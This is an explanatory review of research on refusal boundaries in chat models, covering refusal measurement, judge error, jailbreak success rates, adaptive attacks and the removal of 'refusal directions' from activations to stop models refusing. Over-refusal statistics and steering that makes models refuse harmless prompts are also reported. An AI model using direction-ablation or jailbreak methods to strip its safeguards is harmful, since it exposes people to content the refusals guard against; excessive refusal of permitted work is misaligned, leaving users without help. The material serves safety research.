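# The shape of refusal boundaries in language models, and whether patching failures generalizes

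## What a refusal boundary is and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on examples of helpful conversation, and they also teach it to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware. The refusal boundary is the line between the requests a model refuses and those it answers.

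The boundary rarely falls exactly where the developer wants it. Models answer some harmful requests, often because someone has put them in a jailbreak, a prompt built to make a model answer what it was trained to refuse. They also refuse some harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Developers patch the failures they find by changing the model or the filters around it. How much a patch fixes depends on the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is one smooth surface, fixing one failure may also fix others that nobody has found, but if it winds around many separate gaps, each gap may need its own patch.

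### From prompt to reply

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The software also places the user's text inside a chat template, whose special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. At the template tokens just after the user's text, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) focused on these tokens in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to study how a model forms its response.

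At each position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vector starts as a stored code for the token. Each layer of the network then adds to it twice:

x ← x + Attention(x, vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one position at a time. Every layer reads from the same running vector and adds to it, so researchers call that vector the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When a setting called temperature is zero, the most probable token is always picked, and higher values make the other tokens more likely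 to be picked.

### How training teaches refusal

Nothing in this machinery marks a request as forbidden. Refusal comes from examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer pairs each prompt x_i with a desired reply y_i, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and real help if it is not. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i),

which shrinks as the model gives the desired replies higher probability. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward replies that people prefer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, describe the usual product as a "refusal mechanism", by which a model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

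The training examples specify the right reply at only N points. Between those points, the boundary depends on how the network generalizes, and it can extend too far and take in harmless prompts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients, the changes to the weights that each training example calls for, in Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients of harmful examples were very similar, so they added up along a few directions. Those directions were closer to the change that would make the model refuse a harmless but alarming prompt than to the change that would make it help. Each training step that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests can therefore also make it more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble them, even when the training data label those prompts correctly. The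 mathematical version of this argument holds for small steps, and only when the overlap along the shared directions outweighs everything outside them.

### The boundary as a probability

The software that runs a language model picks tokens partly at random, so the model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. It is therefore natural to measure R(x), the probability that the model refuses prompt x under fixed settings. The refusal boundary is the set of prompts where R(x) = 1/2.

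In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four open models, twenty times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received replies with different labels. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, which gives R = 0.5 if a partial answer counts as not refusing. With only twenty samples, the standard error at R = 0.5 is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11, and pooling four temperatures makes the estimate rougher still. Some of the differences in labels also come from the model that assigned them. The unstable prompts were concentrated in topics where people disagree about harm. By Larsen's criterion, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm.

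A language model also has a finer decision boundary than its refusal boundary. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this finer boundary as the set of prompts at which two complete replies tie for most probable. For one model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and texts of up to 32,768 tokens, the paper counts roughly 10^169,790 decision regions, far too many to map. The refusal boundary is manageable because it divides all those replies into just two groups, refusals and everything else. But someone has to classify the replies, and classification errors move the boundary.

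In activation space the simplest possible boundary is flat. Let h be the activation at a chosen layer and position, w a fixed vector of the same length, and b a number. A linear boundary is the set of h with

w·h = b,

where w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. The model refuses on the side where w·h is larger than b. The margin, the shortest distance from h to the boundary, is

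|w·h − b| / ||w||,

where ||w|| is the length of w. Take two dimensions, with w = (3, 4), b = 10 and h = (4, 2). Then w·h = 20, the length of w is 5, and the margin is 10/5 = 2. Moving h by 2 units straight against w brings it to (2.8, 0.4), where w·h is exactly 10. A shift of the same size in any other direction falls short of the boundary, and a shift at right angles to w never reaches it however large it is.

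### Three spaces

Writers speak of "the boundary" in three different spaces, and a result in one does not carry over to another by itself.

Prompts form a discrete space because the smallest possible edit changes a whole token. Distance between prompts is undefined until a researcher chooses a measure, such as the number of edited words or closeness in meaning. There may be no prompt for which R(x) is exactly 1/2, so in practice the boundary appears as pairs of similar prompts on opposite sides. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses such pairs, each with one harmful and one benign prompt that share a topic and differ only in the user's intent.

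Each layer and position in a model has its own continuous space of activations. A researcher can add any vector to an activation and observe the effect on later layers. But most vectors in that space do not correspond to any prompt, so pushing an activation across the boundary does not show that any text would produce the resulting activation. The separation between types of prompts can also vary by layer. When Chen and colleagues projected the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat onto two dimensions, harmful and over-refused prompts were separate at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers.

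Each point in the space of training settings, such as the learning rate, represents an entire training run. A boundary in this space separates runs that succeed from runs that fail. It doesn't involve prompts or refusals, so claims about how jagged it is are about training.

### Scoring a reply

The cheapest way to sort replies is to search them for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", an old method that is still in use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored about 215,000 replies this way at no cost. It counts a reply as a successful attack if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, has at least ten characters and is not an error message. This method can misclassify replies that apologize and then comply, or that dodge the request without using any phrase on the list.

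The alternative to phrase matching is a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply complied. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time. Of the attacks that the experts judged unsuccessful, it labelled 64.2% successful. The best judge, Llama-3-70B with a suitable instruction, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. Llama Guard, a model built for safety filtering, agreed 72.0% of the time and missed 60.9% of the attacks that the experts judged successful.

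High agreement on one set of replies does not guarantee high agreement on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four judges against 6,642 human labels, on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counted as harmful. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. Attacks can produce garbled replies unlike anything in a judge's training, and some attacks sample thousands of replies and so collect the judge's mistakes. The audit was deliberately hard because people labeled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. On an easier test, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports 94.8% agreement on 97 replies, and all five errors counted a safe reply as a success. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates that two recent judges gave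 the same two models differed by about 30%.

Researchers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out how a judge distorts it. If α is the true rate, the expected reported rate is

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α).

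Suppose half of the attacks on each of two models truly succeed (α = 0.5). On the first model's replies, the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so it reports a success rate of 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. On the second model's replies, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so it reports 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. The models are equally safe and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the first looks less safe because its reported success rate is 14 percentage points higher.

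An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. A prompt that succeeds with probability p on one try succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, the number of samples used in one published attack, this is 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled fifty replies to each of 160 plain requests from a Llama 2 model at high temperature, with no attack, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. With fifty tries, an attacker has about an even chance of at least one success on a prompt with R(x) = 0.986, so the line R(x) = 1/2 is a convention for describing a model and does not mark where safety begins.

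### What the benchmarks contain

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviors: 200 self-contained requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests with a supporting context and 110 with an image. The subjects range from cybercrime to harassment. A reply counts as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote would not run. For copyright requests, the reply must contain the copyrighted text. For most requests, the score therefore measures the model's willingness to comply and is only a weak indication of how dangerous the reply is. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the reply length at 512 tokens, after finding that the length could change the success rate measured by phrase matching by up to 30%.

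JailbreakBench is smaller and pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that illegally used donations. A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on the harmful requests but fail the harmless ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines the harmless side more closely, using 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. They fall into ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violent words with safe targets, and questions about video games. Another 200 unsafe prompts provide contrasts through small edits, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. With its original system prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.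 Removing the system prompt reduced these figures to 14% and 15.6%, so the boundary moved substantially without any change to the weights. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. These results are for 2023 models and are now of historical interest. Later collections such as OR-Bench extend the idea, but *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that they mostly score each prompt alone and so cannot show whether a small rewording would change the result.

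Labeling a prompt "harmful" requires judgment. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political prompts that a well-known evaluation treats as forbidden. They found that one clearly violated the relevant policy, seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule, so answering those two would not be a failure of the refusal boundary.

### Replayed and adaptive attacks

Researchers can test a patch by replaying old attacks, running stored prompts on the patched system to check whether they now fall on the refusal side of the boundary. They can also mount an adaptive attack, creating new prompts with the patch in place to search for any that the system still doesn't refuse.

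On Vicuna, an open chat model, Chao and colleagues measured 80% success for adversarial suffixes, which are machine-found strings that usually look like gibberish. When they replayed the same prompts through a filter that blocks improbable text, success fell to 3%. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines the defense success rate as the relative drop in attack success, which here is (80 − 3)/80, or 96%. A second attack, in which another model rewrites the request in ordinary prose, succeeded 69% of the time both with and without the filter. Neither result accounts for an attacker who knows about the filter, so Chao and colleagues treat replayed results as a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve.

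Prompt injection, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, illustrates how loose the bound can be. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defenses that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could observe outcomes and revise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that the only meaningful test of a defense is the strongest attacker who adapts to its design, with no artificial limit on computing power. Real tests have limited budgets, so when a search finds no successful attack, a different or larger search might still find one.

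### Two idealized boundaries

Suppose first that the refusal region is a single half-space, and that the model refuses whenever the score s = w·h is at least 5. The vector w has length 1, so s is a position along one line. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in thirteen chat models, which gives this assumption some support. Suppose a harmful request scores 9, and four attacks lower its score by 3, 5, 6 and 7, to 6, 4, 3 and 2. The model still refuses under the first attack but complies under the other three.

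The developer has seen only the attack with a shift of 6, and patches it by lowering the threshold from 5 to 3. That also stops the attack with a shift of 5, which nobody had reported. A threshold that stops one attack on this request also stops every attack with a smaller shift, whatever its text looks like. The attack with a shift of 7 still works. But a harmless question that scores 3.5, perhaps because it mentions killing a process, used to get an answer and now gets a refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) is consistent with this example in one respect, since it locates over-refused prompts close to the border between benign and harmful activations.

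Now suppose that the model refuses almost every wording of a harmful request but complies in twenty small, unconnected pockets, and that a random rewording has a 0.1% chance of landing in any given pocket. One try then succeeds 2% of the time, and 200 tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^200, or 98.2%. If the developer finds and closes one pocket, replaying the attacks from that pocket gives a success rate of zero, which makes the fix look complete. But an attacker who starts a new search still has a 97.8% chance of succeeding within 200 tries. With ten pockets closed, the chance is still 87%. However, a patch that fits its pocket closely does not affect harmless users.

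Under the half-space picture, a patch should also lower the success rate of attacks not used to build it and increase over-refusal, while under the pocket picture it should do neither. Researchers cannot distinguish the two pictures by measuring only the attack used to build the patch.

Real models may not match either picture. A boundary can be mostly flat but have holes, or it can curve, so that a patch generalizes only to nearby attacks. Both pictures can also hold at once in different spaces. Wordings that look unrelated as text may all work by lowering the same score. Compliance then forms scattered pockets among prompts but a half-space among activations, and changing one threshold closes many pockets together. Activations can also have structure other than a threshold. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct has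 basins, which are regions where later layers pull nearby activations together. On a harmless request, many token positions had a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal.

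## One direction that controls refusal in thirteen chat models

Much of the evidence for a half-space comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found a refusal direction in each of thirteen chat models. The models came from five families with public weights (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Some developers had taught refusal by supervised fine-tuning and others by methods that reward preferred replies, so the result does not depend on one training method.

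### From two lists of prompts to one vector

The method needs only two lists of prompts and does not change the model's weights. One list had 128 harmful instructions from published collections, and the other had 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests such as writing a speech or describing the benefits of college. Another 32 prompts of each kind formed a validation set for choosing among candidate directions.

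The researchers ran every prompt through the model and recorded the activation at each layer l and at each template token i after the instruction. They then averaged the activations over each list and subtracted:

μ = (1/128) Σ x(t), summed over the harmful prompts t

ν = (1/128) Σ x(t), summed over the harmless prompts t

r = μ − ν

The vector r is the difference in means for that layer and position. Averaging cancels much of what varies within a list, such as the subject of each request, and keeps whatever differs between the two lists.

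For example, suppose the activations have two dimensions and each list has two prompts. The harmful activations are (5, 5) and (7, 3), with mean (6, 4), and the harmless ones are (2, 1) and (4, −1), with mean (3, 0). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is (0.6, 0.8). The component along this unit vector is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 for the harmful activation (5, 5) and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for the harmless activation (2, 1).

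Each combination of layer and position gives its own r. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, which makes 160 candidates. To compare them with little computation, Arditi and colleagues relied on each model starting nearly all its refusals with one of a few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The total probability P of those tokens at the start of the reply roughly approximates the refusal probability R(x). Their score is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), which is zero when P is 1/2, so a score of zero marks an approximate refusal boundary.

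They picked the candidate whose removal gave the lowest average score on the harmful validation prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. And the vector could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may do little more than promote certain opening words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an example of this in small Qwen3 and Gemma models, where intervening along a late-layer direction made every reply open like a refusal. In Gemma, the direction translated into words such as "Regret" and "Alas".

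### Removing and adding the direction

In the removal test, the researchers removed the component along the chosen direction from every activation in the network while the model processed 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. In the two-dimensional example, this moves (5, 5) to (0.8, −0.6) and (7, 3) to (3.04, −2.28), leaving both points with a component of zero along that direction.

The models refused nearly all the requests without the intervention, but with it they refused far fewer and gave unsafe replies. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe dropped from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ partly because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama 3 70B with the direction removed offered to help and then explained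 that the Earth is round.

The researchers also tested the reverse, adding r to the activations at the layer it came from while the model processed 100 harmless requests. In the example, this moves the harmless prompts from (2, 1) to (5, 5) and from (4, −1) to (7, 3), where the harmful prompts lie. Models that normally answered such requests now refused them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

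The strength of the effect varied by model. After removal, the average log-odds of refusal on the validation prompts ranged from −4.2 in Qwen 72B (a probability of about 1.4%) to −14.4 in Gemma 2B. After addition, the average ranged from 7.7 in Llama 3 8B (more than 99.9%) down to 0.13 in Llama 3 70B (about 53%). In Llama 3 70B, adding the whole difference between the harmful and harmless means moved a typical harmless prompt only to the refusal boundary. If refusal in that model depended only on the position along r at that layer, the model should have refused the shifted prompts as firmly as it refuses harmful requests.

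Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The tests support this conclusion well for these models and prompts, except that adding the direction had a weak effect in Llama 3 70B. Removing the direction also seems to affect something more abstract than vocabulary, since Llama 3 8B could still write its usual refusal sentence when a user asked it to say those words.

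### Why a switch does not reveal the shape of the boundary

Moving activations along this direction causes refusal to turn on or off, but the two tests do not show that the refusal boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the direction.

If the model in the four-point example refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 4.5, it refuses both harmful prompts and answers both harmless ones. Removing the component along r lowers the first coordinates of the harmful points to 0.8 and 3.04, so the model answers. Adding r raises those of the harmless points to 5 and 7, so the model refuses. Both tests succeed even though the boundary is a vertical line and r is 53 degrees from its perpendicular.

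Three other rules agree with this one on every point in the experiment. The model might refuse whenever the second coordinate exceeds 2, only when both conditions hold, which gives a boundary with a corner, or whenever the component along r exceeds 4.5, which gives the flat boundary perpendicular to r. At (7, −1), which the experiment didn't test, the model would refuse under the earlier rule but answer under these three. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which leaves far more room for such disagreements.

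The angle also affects measurements of distance. Under the first rule, the point (7, 3) has a margin of 2.5, but it must move 2.5/0.6, or about 4.2 units, along r to reach the boundary. The distance a prompt must move along r before refusal stops is therefore an upper limit on its margin.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that the difference in means points straight across a flat boundary when the boundary is perpendicular to one of the data's principal axes, the axes that describe how a cloud of points spreads. Differences in other directions then cancel in the averages. Activations may not meet this condition. If two clusters have the same bell-shaped spread, with covariance matrix Σ, the best separating direction in standard theory is Σ⁻¹r. Suppose the variance in the example is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The best direction is then (3/4, 4/1) = (0.75, 4), about 26 degrees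 away from r. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared the difference in means with two standard classifiers on 36 datasets, and notes that a classifier that takes the spread into account often finds a direction along which the clusters overlap less.

Even the best separating direction describes only the prompts in the sample, and many boundaries can fit in a wide gap between two clusters. Arditi and colleagues deliberately widened the gap by filtering the validation and test sets to remove harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This makes the tests cleaner, since every remaining prompt starts on the expected side, but it also discards the borderline cases that would be most useful for locating the boundary.

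One later experiment is relevant to whether the boundary is a flat plane. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extracted a refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and removed it from the output of a single layer. Of 100 harmful requests, 33 switched from an answer to a refusal and 17 from a refusal to an answer. Five random directions of the same size changed no outcomes, so the refusal direction clearly mattered. Removal sets every activation's component along the direction to zero, so if the boundary at that layer were a plane perpendicular to the direction, all the activations would have ended up on the same side and outcomes could have changed only one way. Because they changed both ways, the result is evidence against such a plane in this model. It doesn't establish the boundary's actual shape, because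 the intervention covered every token position, and changes at earlier positions could have influenced the outcome through later layers. Removing the same direction in a different way did reduce OLMo-3's refusals to zero.

### What else the vector may contain

Arditi and colleagues chose the vector from 160 candidates by its effect on the validation set. The final tests used new prompts, so the good results are not an artifact of fitting that set. But the vector's success reveals little about the other 159 candidates and does not show that it is unique. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found clearly different directions for different kinds of refusal, all with nearly the same effect on how often the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues call their paper an existence proof and say that their extraction method is probably not optimal.

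A researcher also can't skip the selection step and judge a vector by its geometry. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured the distance between the two means for 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relation between that distance and how well a shift along the difference between them controlled the behavior. The formula also matters. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) constructs an idealized case in which one constant shift turns every unwanted reply into a wanted one, but the direction of greatest variance in the data is nearly at right angles to that shift.

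A deeper problem is that the harmful prompts in the two lists are also the ones the model refuses, and the harmless prompts are the ones it answers, so r mixes recognizing harm with deciding to refuse. It may also reflect topic and style, since requests about hacking differ from requests about grammar in many ways. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could stand for "harm" or "danger".

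Their own data give some reason to think so. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through four base models, the versions that exist before chat training and do not refuse. Activations for harmful prompts pointed much more strongly along the chat model's refusal direction than activations for harmless ones did, so at least part of the direction exists in these models before they learn to refuse.

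Reblitz-Richardson found a weaker link in OLMo-3. The base model's difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The two findings are compatible, because harmful and harmless prompts can also differ along a direction far from the difference in their means. Still, the OLMo-3 result suggests that chat training created most of the refusal direction.

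Researchers can reduce the mixing by sorting prompts by whether the model refused them. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) presented 64 scenes as both statements and questions and computed the difference between the inputs that a model refused and those it did not. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) also sorted by observed refusal, then used the direction to compare open and multiple-choice versions of the same hazardous questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the direction. As multiple-choice questions they had about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts, and the model almost never refused them. Both versions covered equally hazardous subject matter, so similarity to this direction does not depend only on whether the content is dangerous. In Qwen3-8B the pattern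 was much weaker and noisier.

Sorting prompts by whether the model refuses them does not completely separate harm from refusal, because most refused prompts are still the more harmful ones. Matching the harmful and harmless lists by topic may remove too much. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites work by Petrov in which a harmless list on the same topics as the harmful one yielded no working refusal direction. Either topic differences had supplied part of the original signal, or the close match cancelled the refusal signal along with the topic differences.

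### Replications on newer models

The thirteen models date from 2023 and 2024, and none of them writes out its reasoning before it replies. Later work has repeated the removal test on newer models, with mixed results.

In two ordinary chat models, Reblitz-Richardson reduced refusal of held-out harmful requests to zero, from 57.5% in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% in Qwen2.5-7B. In a third, Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure reduced refusal only from 90% to 47.5%. It also lowered that model's accuracy on a test of moral judgment from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%. The refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B seems to carry other information that the model uses.

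Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, so a refusal can develop over many tokens. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four of these models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They compared prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered, and built one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning tokens. The table gives the percentage of refusals on 487 held-out prompts, which include borderline cases.

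| Model | Before removal | Prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The replication looks weaker on the 24 harder prompts that all four models had always refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored replies to these prompts from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific compliance. After they removed a refusal direction, average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. Removal also typically reduced performance on harmless tests of mathematics, science and reasoning by 5% to 30% in relative terms, whereas Arditi and colleagues had seen little change in general ability.

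The two studies disagree about GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed refusal. One direction reversed 4% of refusals, a second reversed none, and a third reversed 88% but only by making the text incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured average compliance of 0.52 to 0.56 on the 24 hard prompts. Their prompt direction left about 40% of replies unfinished, but their reasoning direction left only 4% unfinished and did nearly as well, so broken output probably doesn't explain the whole result. The studies used different prompts and different tests of coherence. The safest reading is that a single direction can partly control refusal in this model, but its effect depends heavily on how researchers extract and apply it.

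*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) shows why the direction can give only partial control over refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused and shifted the model's activations away from refusal. The model then complied with 39% of the requests when they kept its original reasoning text, 70% when there was no reasoning text, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under the shift. When they gave the unshifted model that new reasoning, it complied with 48%. Text the model has already written can therefore preserve a refusal or undo one. For such a model, a boundary defined only by activations at the end of the prompt is incomplete, because the outcome also depends on the tokens that follow.

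Removing refusal directions affects newer models to varying degrees. Young compared five pairs of older and newer open models, including recent Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral releases, and found that the newer model kept from 1 percentage point less refusal to 37 points more. The models in these later removal tests have at most about 32 billion parameters, so the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models that Arditi and colleagues tested are still the largest in this line of work. It is not yet known whether one direction has the same control over refusal in the much more capable closed models of 2026.

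## Several refusal directions, and recognizing harm without refusing

A difference in means is one way to find a direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from random vectors instead and adjusted them until they had the desired effect on a model's replies. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of directions that control refusal, including some at right angles to the difference in means.

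### Searching for directions by their effect

The search keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the vector r. It scores r by much the same tests that Arditi and colleagues used to choose among their candidates: adding r should cause refusal, and removing it should end refusal without changing replies to harmless requests. Each shortfall contributes to a loss,

L(r) = c₁ L_add + c₂ L_remove + c₃ L_retain,

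where the constants set how much each part counts. Gradient descent calculates how L would change with each coordinate of r, moves r a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats. The search therefore depends more directly than a difference in means on what the vector does to the replies.

The resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and did less damage to the model's other behavior. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference in means lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the new vector lowered it only to 51.4. The search still depended partly on the older method, because Wollschläger and colleagues produced the target replies by adding or removing the difference in means, so they were looking for vectors that reproduce its effects.

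They then looked for several vectors b₁, …, b_N at once, all at right angles to one another, such that every mixture

r = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N, with every a_i ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

also controls refusal. This set of directions is a concept cone. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), it contains every direction pointing up, right or anywhere between. The weights cannot be negative, because subtracting a vector that promotes refusal would work against the others.

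To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and removed each one in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions across the models, but the worst directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model).

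A model can have a cone of refusal directions and still have a flat refusal boundary. Take the four points used earlier, with harmful prompts at (5, 5) and (7, 3) and harmless ones at (2, 1) and (4, −1). Suppose a prompt's score is 0.6 times its first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second, and the model refuses when the score exceeds 4.5. Removing the first coordinate lowers the harmful prompts' scores to 4.0 and 2.4, and removing the second lowers them to 3.0 and 4.2, so the model answers in both cases. Adding 5 to either coordinate of the harmless prompts raises their scores to between 4.6 and 6.0, so the model refuses. Both axes therefore pass the removal and addition tests, and so does every direction between them.

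A single flat boundary has produced a two-dimensional cone, because each axis of the cone points partly along the one direction that affects refusal. If N perpendicular vectors contribute equally to that direction, each has a cosine similarity of 1/√N with it, which is 0.71 for two vectors and 0.45 for five. This drop in similarity could also explain why larger cones contain weaker directions. The more interesting question is whether the directions in a cone affect refusal through separate mechanisms.

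### Why a right angle does not guarantee independence

If two directions are at right angles, removing one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix them.

Suppose an activation is (4, 3, 12), with v pointing along the first coordinate and r along the second. Removing v gives (0, 3, 12), and the component along r is still 3. Now suppose that when the first coordinate exceeds 1, the next layer adds the excess to the second. The original activation becomes (4, 6, 12), while the altered one stays at (0, 3, 12), so removing v halves the component along r one layer later. An MLP contains many such thresholds.

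Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen in real models. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and removing either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if, at every layer,

cos(x, r) = cos(x with v removed, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x with r removed, v),

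where x is the activation and cos is cosine similarity. The example fails this test. At the second layer, cos(x, r) is 6/14, or 0.43, in the normal run and 3/12.4, or 0.24, after the removal of v. In practice the search penalizes differences between the two sides, so the directions it finds are only approximately independent, and it checks them only at the last token of harmful prompts.

Starting from the difference in means, the researchers searched for new directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of all the earlier ones. They found several that controlled refusal significantly better than random vectors did. The attack success rate from removing a direction declined as the list grew, so there is no clear cutoff for how many to count. This decline may be because the model has only a few independent routes to refusal, or because each added independence condition makes the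 search harder.

In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional independent direction removed. Removing four together was more effective than removing the difference in means, and removing more added little. Removing several differences in means taken from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions contribute different things, although those contributions could still add up to one score that determines whether the model refuses. Text can also suppress at least one of these directions. Adversarial suffixes built to suppress the first one succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing it.

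### Eleven kinds of refusal

These searches used only harmful requests, but assistants also decline requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or assume they are human. Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refused requests. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. The categories formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing information or abilities.

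The researchers then added each direction while Gemma processed 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. In their main results, they added the directions so strongly that the model refused at least 92% of each kind of prompt. Any two directions look alike when the model refuses nearly everything, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. The table shows some of these, with strength in the study's own units.

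| Source of the direction | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Unqualified advice | 30 | 98% | 82% |
| Treating the model as human | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treating the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 30 | 91% | 38% |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 60 | 95% | 69% |

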